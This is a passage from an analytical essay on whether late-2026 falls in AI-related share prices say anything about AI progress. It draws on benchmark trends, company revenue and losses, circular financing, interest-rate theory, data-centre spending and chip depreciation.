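where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points.

| Date | METR time horizon of the best public models | Highest Epoch score |
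|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | – |
| August 2025 | More than 2 hours | 150 |
| February 2026 | More than 10 hours | – |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 174 |

METR's latest figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with earlier ones. Estimates for the longest horizons also have wide margins of error. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch's highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by 24 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5. Neither measure covers everything AI might do, and a model that is excellent at software may still be no help to a nurse.

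### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best public model, on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. News agencies put the loss in market value at between $589 billion and $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

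Investors worried that Nvidia might sell fewer chips. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the earlier model on which it built R1 cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out research and failed experiments, but it suggested that companies could make good models with far fewer chips than people had assumed. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell. Shares in Apple, Meta and Salesforce, which could benefit from cheaper models, rose the same day.

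This fall therefore followed an improvement in AI. A competitor of Nvidia's customers had found a cheaper way to get similar results, which was bad news for Nvidia. Nvidia's shares recovered about half of the loss the next day and were back at their earlier price by June, as the big technology companies kept increasing their orders. The recovery doesn't prove that the sellers were irrational, because cheaper models could have either reduced the need for chips or attracted enough new users to increase it.

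The timing suggests that prices do not always respond at once to news about technology. When share prices fell, R1 had been available for a week, and the model with the $5.6 million training run for a month. The obvious change between the Friday and the Monday was in public attention, as DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States.

### Software companies, early 2026

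A year later, another group of companies lost value because AI seemed to be getting better. Wood's *Are we in an AI bubble?* describes how shares in software companies such as Salesforce fell when new models came out, because investors feared that the models would erode the companies' advantage. The worst days came after Anthropic released add-ons for its office-task program, Claude Cowork, at the end of January 2026. One add-on reviewed contracts and did other legal work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, which both sell legal services or information, fell by more than 15%. A fund that tracks American software companies was soon about 30% below its peak from the previous September.

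When the software companies' shares fell, investors were closer to gaining faith in AI than losing it, though someone who looked only at an index of technology shares might have thought the reverse. But investors' mood was mixed. In the same week, Microsoft's shares fell about 10% in one day because its cloud business had grown more slowly than investors hoped while its AI spending rose sharply.

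The fall in software shares reflected investors' fear of future competition. Investors can be wrong about that, so the fall is not evidence that AI could replace the software. The best public models did improve, and their time horizon roughly doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, from about five hours to more than ten. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, still called the idea that AI would replace software illogical, arguing that AI systems would use existing programs instead of rebuilding them. He had an interest in calming investors, but the objection is reasonable. A company can also keep its customers for years after a cheaper alternative appears, because switching is expensive and risky.

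### Autumn 2026

The largest of the three falls began after 6 October 2026, when Nvidia's shares reached a record. By 20 November they had lost 47.5%, while the Nasdaq had lost 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to the Axios article *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On 20 November alone, Nvidia fell by 14% and the Nasdaq by 5.3%. A week later, 中财网 reported that Nvidia was down about 48% from its peak, which suggests that the shares had not really recovered.

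Bomey lists many causes. Some were specific to Nvidia, including a scandal over Huang, his exit, and a Reuters report that the American financial regulator was investigating the company's accounts. Others affected the whole industry. Lenders had become more cautious, voters in the November elections had backed bans on new data centres, and politicians in both parties wanted closer control of chip exports. Investors also doubted that companies could keep spending so much on AI.

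We can't tell from news reports how much each cause contributed, but the order of events rules some of them out as full explanations. The scandal broke in November, so it can't explain the fall in Nvidia's share price in October. Even before Nvidia's shares peaked, some analysts expected the boom in AI shares to end, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* Nvidia's shares fell about four times as much as the S&P 500, so a general rise in interest rates is unlikely to have been the main reason.

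The size of the loss doesn't show what caused it either. In the earlier worked example, with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, a company would lose 47.5% of its value if investors cut their profit forecast by 47.5%. It would lose the same amount if the forecast didn't change and the discount rate rose to 12.5%, or if the forecast fell by 30% and the discount rate rose to 9.7%. Nvidia had in fact just reported strong results and raised its 2027 revenue forecast.

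AI models kept improving during these weeks. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record. At the average pace since September 2024, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equalled that score. Nvidia's share price almost halved between 6 October and 20 November. Over the same period, time horizons grew by about a third if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

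### The proof of 20 November

On the day Nvidia's share price fell by 14%, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI called the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and guided the approach, but he said Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

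Anthropic's shares also fell on 20 November, the day of the proof. Bomey reports that they lost 8.5% and closed at $88.91. The company had gone public the day before at $83 a share, and the price had reached $115.10 soon after trading began. Lamont had been waiting for this listing, but by the end of its second day it was not clearly a success.

The strong form of the bubble argument depends on the claim that prices fall like this only when AI has stopped improving. The coincidence disproves that claim, because the models of autumn 2026 were improving faster than before by both measures. It also shows that people who follow AI mainly through the business pages can get the wrong impression of its progress, since those pages treated 20 November as a disastrous day for AI.

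Share prices may still have something to do with what AI can do. If prices in early October were based on investors expecting AI to improve even faster than it did, steady progress could have disappointed them. Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on Epoch's index, which makes this less likely, but nobody knows how much progress investors expected. Both measures also depend on models that companies have released, so a slowdown inside the laboratories in October might not have shown up until the following year.

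The proof is poor evidence about Anthropic's profits, because few customers pay for number theory. An investor could reasonably have read about the proof and sold the shares anyway. It would also be unfair to make much of the exact day, since news released on a Friday may reach most investors after the market has closed. But Nvidia's shares were still down by about 48% the following week, when the proof was well known.

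Three episodes are also a small sample, and people remember them because the falls were dramatic. A proper test would take every month since 2022, measure how much AI shares moved relative to the rest of the market, and check whether those moves followed unexpected results on the measures of capability. It would treat chip makers, AI developers and software companies separately, because the same improvement can help one group and hurt another, as happened with DeepSeek.

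### Doubts about demand

Some of the investors who sold in autumn 2026 may have been right to doubt how useful AI is to businesses. On 25 October, while prices were falling, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reported the view of the chief economist of Apollo, a large investment firm, that AI had earned American companies outside the technology industry nothing. He also saw no sign that it was raising productivity growth. If he is right, AI's customers will eventually spend less, and the falling prices would partly reflect a real weakness in AI's usefulness to them. AI could still be rapidly becoming more capable.

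Similar doubts had already moved prices in August 2025, when the S&P 500 lost $1 trillion in value after the MIT survey of companies' disappointing AI pilot projects, according to Fortune (2025). The index rose again that Friday, when the head of the American central bank hinted that he might cut interest rates. His speech could not have changed the survey's findings on whether companies benefited from AI.

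## Which financial facts do say something about whether AI is useful?

Sceptics in autumn 2026 had some financial evidence for their view. A benchmark measures whether a model can do tasks that a tester chose, but a business finds out whether the model helps with its own work, after counting what it pays people to check the answers and correct the mistakes. If AI didn't help, most businesses would eventually stop paying for it, however well it did in tests. Weak sales would be a much better reason to doubt that AI is useful than a fall in share prices.

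The table ranks the main kinds of financial evidence, starting with those that bear most directly on usefulness.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers renew at a price that covers the cost | AI is worth more to them than it costs to provide | It takes years to observe |
| Revenue from independent customers | Buyers expect to benefit | It leaves out free use, and buyers may only be experimenting |
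| Sales of chips and data centres | Builders expect customers later | Suppliers may be funding the buyers |
| AI companies' losses | Prices do not cover costs | Costs include research on future models |
| Interest rates | Investors' beliefs about future growth | Many other things move them |
| Share prices | Investors' beliefs about future profit | Profit depends on much besides usefulness |

### What customers pay

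Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. These figures come from the company's amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue was $13.07 billion in all of 2025 and $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). At their third-quarter rate, the two companies together would take in $108 billion a year.

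Quarterly revenue is better evidence than "annualized revenue", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than people had believed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the company had given investors the higher figure a month before. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) says the higher figure came from the media and that the gap is due to a difference in method. The quarterly results fit the lower figure better. Landymore reports that revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, or roughly 14% a month. At that rate, third-quarter revenue of $10 billion implies about $3.8 billion in September, or $46 billion a year.

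A sceptic could fairly reply that this money is too new to prove much. Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so at most 8% of it can come from spending that customers have kept up for a whole year. The rest might include spending by many companies that are trying AI because their competitors are, and some of them will stop. Renewals in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of whether AI is useful than growth in 2026.

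Sceptics can also point to the lack of a productivity boom. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds no boom in American data up to early 2026, and one of the most careful measures had been drifting down since 2024. But $108 billion is small compared with an American economy of about $31 trillion. Even if all of the two companies' customers were American and gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be about 1% of output, and ordinary fluctuations could hide it. The lack of a boom is therefore good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the economy, but it doesn't show much about whether AI helps the people who pay for it.

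### What revenue leaves out

Revenue doesn't include the benefit to people who use AI for free, and by Horan's figure only 3% of ChatGPT and Copilot users pay. It also leaves out whatever paying customers gain beyond the price. If a translator would pay $200 a month for a model but a subscription costs $20, only $20 of that value shows up in revenue.

Price cuts widen this gap. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At the old prices, revenue from the same usage would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore explain part of any slowdown in revenue growth that might look like fading interest.

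Subsidies distort revenue in the other direction. When investors cover part of the cost, as they did for Uber's passengers, customers may buy a service that they would refuse at full price. Their payments still show that they expect some benefit, but that benefit may be smaller than the cost of providing the service. In that case, society would be better off using the chips and electricity for something else.

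### What a loss measures

OpenAI lost more than $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Landymore. That works out to about $2.09 spent for each dollar of revenue. Horan's figure for 2024 was $2.25, so the ratio had hardly improved in two years, even though revenue had grown about elevenfold. This lack of improvement is one of the sceptics' best arguments against OpenAI as an investment.

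OpenAI's loss is much weaker evidence of what its models can do. A loss is the amount by which costs exceed revenue, and OpenAI's costs include research on models that nobody can buy yet. A company that stopped developing new models could report a smaller loss the next quarter even though its technology had not improved.

The size of a reported loss also depends on what accountants include. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents that Zitron saw. TechSpot gives $21 billion, which is $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue. The other $17.5 billion must have come from items outside that spending. Blake gives $8.5 billion, which is the cash OpenAI used up that year.

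Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blames computing power that it rented at short notice, which cost $5 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan adds that $2 billion of the quarter's costs came from a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that programme, which has no bearing on Claude's abilities, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

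Losses would count against AI's usefulness if customers left when companies raised prices to cover their costs. OpenAI has put off raising prices that far. Blake reports that the company expects to use up about $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. Until prices cover costs, outsiders can only guess how many customers would stay.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Sales are weaker evidence of demand when the seller has given the buyer the money. Storm's worry about circular financing is that this happens throughout the AI industry. A deal that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 shows how it works:

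1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft provides that computing power with Nvidia's chips, which it has to buy.
4. Microsoft counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue, and Nvidia counts Microsoft's orders as chip sales.

Part of the money that Nvidia invests can thus return to it as revenue. The deal is not a sham, because Nvidia gets shares in Anthropic, but it raises Nvidia's sales without adding any new customer for AI.

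The two investments could pay for at most half of the $30 billion, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. If it spread its purchases over five years, Microsoft would receive $6 billion a year. Microsoft's and Nvidia's money could cover $3 billion of that, or about 4% of the $75 billion that Azure took in during the year to June 2025. Even if Nvidia's full $10 billion came back to it as sales within a year, it would make up only about 3% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the early 2026 rate of $300 billion a year. In February 2026 Nvidia also agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which would raise the maximum share to about 13%. Nvidia's investments in these two companies could therefore account for a noticeable part of its sales, but not most of them.

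This deal inflates the sales of Microsoft and Nvidia. It doesn't inflate the $17 billion that Anthropic collected from its own customers, unless Anthropic's investors are also buying its models. Some of them do business with the company, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main holders of one class of its shares as "strategic business partners". But when a cloud company resells Claude to a bank, the money comes from the bank.

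Spending by start-ups is harder to interpret. A young software company may spend millions of dollars of venture capital on access to Claude or GPT and sell its own product at a loss. On paper it is an independent customer, but if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI, it might close, and the model makers' revenue would fall even though the models worked as well as before.

A much worse version of this happened during the telecoms boom, when Qwest, an American carrier, swapped network capacity with other carriers and booked the proceeds as sales. In 2004 it paid $250 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had fraudulently reported more than $3.8 billion of revenue, some of it from such swaps. The 2025 deal differs in that the companies announced it publicly and Anthropic needs the computing power it is buying.

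### False claims about AI

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate during a boom, because mentioning AI makes it easier to raise money. "AI washing" means overstating how much a product uses AI or how well it works, and CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* calls the practice widespread. American regulators have acted against several companies for it.

Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed that its AI used clients' spending and social media data to pick investments. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it had never used the data this way, but it kept making similar claims. It paid a $225,000 penalty in March 2024.

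Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants and said it removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed, for a time, to disclose that the speech recognition belonged to another company.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, said the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the agency finalized its order in February 2025.

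All three companies settled, so no court tested the findings. If the findings are right, they are a good reason to distrust these firms, but they are poor evidence about AI in general, much as the fraud at Theranos was poor evidence about blood tests. Delphia's case doesn't show how well AI picks shares, because Delphia had not built the system it described. Presto is a partial exception. Its reliance on people suggests that taking orders at a noisy drive-through was still hard for its software in 2023, though that is evidence about only one task, from years ago.

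A false claim about a whole field does more harm than one about a single company. When telecoms executives repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, they misled investors in honest companies too. The AI equivalent would be an exaggerated account of what the best models can do, so it matters who tests those models.

### Checking claims from outside

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, ran it on the public version of o3 the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI lied. But anyone who bought access to o3 because of the announcement got a weaker model than they expected.

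The announcement was exaggerated, but it was about a year or less ahead of what customers could use. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

An outside test lets people judge a model without relying on the company's word if the testers write the questions, keep the answers secret, run the model themselves and publish whatever they find. FrontierMath fell short of this at first because OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems. Many people learned this only after the announcement. A proof written in Lean requires less trust because anyone with the software can check it, even if its author has something to sell.

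Outside testers can measure usefulness as well as capability. METR found in an experiment that programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. The result embarrassed the industry, which was promising the opposite, and no company could have hidden it. Such experiments are rarer than benchmarks and go out of date within months, so revenue is still the main evidence about usefulness across the whole economy.

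### What interest rates imply about transformative AI

Interest rates could also reflect investors' beliefs about AI. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, either by raising economic growth to 30% a year or by causing human extinction.

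People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the economy's expected growth rate, ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later (partly because they might die), and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

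The three economists also built a version of their model that allows for uncertainty about when or whether transformative AI will come. They assumed that its yearly chance of arriving was 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% after that, with a 15% risk that it would cause extinction. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. Either investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive soon, or they were making an enormous mistake.

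Share prices are a worse guide to such beliefs. Suppose that profits grow as fast as the economy, and ignore risk. Putting the Ramsey rule into the growing-perpetuity formula gives

V = P/(ρ + σg − g) = P/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, companies are worth 33 times their profit when the economy grows by 2% a year, but only 17 times when it grows by 5%. Faster growth halves their value because it raises the discount rate by more than it raises the growth of profits. With σ below 1, faster growth would raise their value.

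Some of the evidence for the Ramsey rule comes from inflation-protected bonds. In America, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on these bonds tended to come before faster growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found a similar pattern using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Direct evidence about extinction is impossible to get, so the paper cites studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But nobody has observed growth of 30% a year, and the rule may not hold that far outside experience.

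Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) doubts that the owners of capital keep most of the gains from fundamental inventions, and asks, "Was Gutenberg a billionaire?" Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. It may bring new goods, for example, and someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a reason to save for it. Alisdair McKay, an economist interviewed by Horwich, doubts that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Chow and his co-authors have a partial answer, which is that wealthy investors affect interest rates far more than the average household does.

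Theorists disagree about whether AI that takes over most work would raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, calculates that people would race to build up wealth before AI took over most work, pushing rates up substantially. Blockworks notes that in a later paper he concludes such AI could lower rates even while growth accelerates.

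The simple version of the theory does not fit well with how bond yields have moved around the release of new AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. American government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, when the Ramsey rule predicts a rise. Taken literally, the paper's economic model implies that the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. However, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

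Lower yields on government debt could also reflect optimism about AI. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron note in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth brings in much more tax but barely raises government spending. That makes government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more.

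It is unclear whether interest rates have risen since 2020 because investors have started to expect transformative AI. In the model of Chow and his co-authors, a 20% chance of it by 2043 would add 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and many estimates of America's long-run real rate have risen by about that much. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), who call the rise a puzzle in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in the days around AI releases and found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

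Because the direction of the effect is disputed, interest rates are weak evidence of what investors believe and even weaker evidence of what AI will do. Even if the direction were settled, low rates would not show that AI is useless, because a technology can save lawyers and programmers a lot of time without making the economy grow by 30% a year.

### How past forecasts turned out

If people in a boom expect too much of a technology, their forecasts should turn out too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within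 six months usually took six to eighteen.

Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of his forecasting panel did. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that models would not complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time until the end of 2026, but models did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

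Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he reports his own errors, including having given only a 7% chance to a breakthrough of this kind in mathematics by the end of 2027. Other forecasters were less wrong than his panel. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, though the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most people on Todd's panel expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none.

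Revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had passed $100 billion by July. That figure may be too high, since OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than people thought. But the two companies' third-quarter accounts imply $108 billion, so they still passed $90 billion months early. Todd may also have been too optimistic in his median forecast for the leading AI companies, which was $225 billion by the end of the year, about twice the third-quarter figure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

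## Could a crash slow AI progress?

In 2025 and 2026, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, but its makers also had more money for computing power every quarter. A crash could change that and slow AI progress, even if the bubble were no evidence of what the models can do. Lower share and bond prices would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. They would then build fewer data centres, researchers would have less computing power for experiments and training runs, and new models would improve more slowly, though the effect can weaken at each step.

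### Who pays for the data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For most of the boom, their existing businesses paid for this easily. But their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

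The four companies' free cash flow was about minus $25 billion in the third quarter alone, according to a report from 中财网, CFi.CN, *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Their cash capital spending had risen by 108% in a year, while cash from operations had risen by only 10.4%. Microsoft was the only one of the four whose operating cash still covered its capital spending. In September, the London firm Arete Research had projected that capital spending would take nearly all the operating cash of the largest cloud companies in 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. By the end of October, Ehsan (2026) described the shortfall at the five biggest technology companies as widening fast in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*.

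These figures imply that cash from operations paid for roughly seven eighths of the four companies' capital spending in the third quarter, and that savings, loans and new shares paid for the rest. If outside investors had provided no more money and the companies had paid no dividends, the companies could still have spent about $185 billion, over 60% more than they spent in the same quarter of 2025. So investors could not halve these companies' spending just by withdrawing their money. For spending to fall that far, the companies would have to decide that the data centres were not worth building.

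Other builders depend much more on outside money, including OpenAI, which has no profits to spend. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Oracle's huge contract to supply OpenAI marked a shift from cash to debt, because Oracle did not have the cash to build what it had promised. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the following month. Meta is also paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then rent.

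New shares have become another important source of funding. Lichtenberg reports that the seven largest technology companies bought back $144 billion more of their shares than they sold in the year to November 2024, but now sell far more than they buy back. By late October, Meta had started to sell $35 billion of stock to pay for part of its AI spending.

Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford who took part in the same discussion as West, thinks people make too much of where the money comes from. He cites a 1958 theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, which says that under ideal conditions a company's worth depends on the profits its investments earn, not on how it paid for them. If a company spends $400 billion and gets $50 billion back, its shareholders are $350 billion poorer whether it used savings or loans. Cummings is right about the shareholders, but whether a company survives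 matters more for AI progress, and he accepts that debt affects this. A company that builds with its own cash can carry on after its shares fall, but one that needs a new loan every few months may have to stop.

### From share prices to construction

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require before they will fund a project. Suppose a company can build a cluster of chips for $100 million and earn $25 million a year from it for six years. At a cost of capital of 8%, those earnings are worth $116 million today, so the company should build it. At 14%, they are worth $97 million, which is less than the cluster costs, so the company should not build it.

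Lower share prices also make new shares a more expensive way to raise money. A company worth $1 trillion that raises $100 billion gives its new shareholders 9% of the business. If its value halves first, it has to give them 17%.

Investors have already punished Meta for planning to spend more. Its shares fell by 7% in October after it reported good results but raised the lower end of its spending forecast. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) points out that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no danger. But he thinks the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

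By the end of October, over three weeks after Nvidia's shares peaked, the fall had not reduced the four companies' plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but told investors, "We can fund this plan." Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. All of this came before the worst of the November falls, so the companies' forecasts in early 2027 will be a better test.

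Contracts will also delay any cut in spending. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, together more than five times its capital spending for 2026. Railway shareholders in the 1840s were bound in much the same way, and British railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. Companies can renegotiate contracts, though, and a bankrupt customer won't honour them.

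Some commentators would welcome a slowdown. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower building would push developers towards useful applications. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026), a Wall Street veteran calls limits on funding "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Like Perez's idea of a deployment period after a crash, these arguments concern profits and practical use, and the best models could still improve more slowly.

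### How long chips stay useful

Most of the AI chips that companies have already installed would keep running after a crash, because electricity is a small part of what they cost. Chips are scarce for now. Amazon's cloud business has sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) refers in its title to a time when "scarcity turns to surplus", and a surplus would lower rental prices. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers were paying $2 to $3 an hour to rent one in 2025, so even if the price fell by 90%, the owner would earn more by running the chip than by turning it off.

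The owner might well go bankrupt at that price, since the rent would no longer repay the loan used to buy the chip. Whoever bought the data centre from the creditors could then rent it out cheaply, as happened with fibre after 2000. Researchers who still had money would get more compute for each dollar.

People disagree about how quickly chips lose their value. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, while Storm expects AI chips to be obsolete in two or three. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of spreading the cost over too many years, and estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answered that its customers spread the cost over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Also in 2025, Amazon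 cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its chips has a large effect on its reported profit. If it buys $120 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years, it reports a cost of $20 billion a year. Over three years, it reports $40 billion a year, even though the chips do the same work.

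Part of the dispute comes from confusing a chip's working life with its price. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour when the chip was new and scarce. Within two years the price had fallen by well over half, although the chip computed as fast as ever. Burry's complaint is mainly about the price. Working life matters more for AI progress, and the evidence so far supports Nvidia's position, though it comes from years when there were customers for almost any chip.

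Even six years is short by the standards of earlier booms. Fibre-optic cable lasts 25 years or more, so cable that nobody needed in 2001 could still carry traffic in the 2020s. Railways are a closer match, because iron rails wore out quickly while the cuttings, tunnels and embankments survived. At one busy spot in Derby, iron rails lasted less than six months, until the railway laid steel there in 1857. Google's spending is split in a similar way. In the third quarter, about 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years.

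An investor who bought a bankrupt AI company's data centre in 2033 would get a useful building and a valuable power connection, but the chips inside would be old. If nobody paid to replace them, the compute left over from the boom would shrink within a few years.

### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

The most detailed published estimate of what less compute would do to AI progress comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and treats it as a function of two things:

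Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A measures how good the training algorithms are. If A doubles, a developer gets the same model from half the compute. In growth rates, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to extra compute. So far, better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. With E for the compute used in experiments, the model assumes that in the long run

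growth of A = k × growth of E

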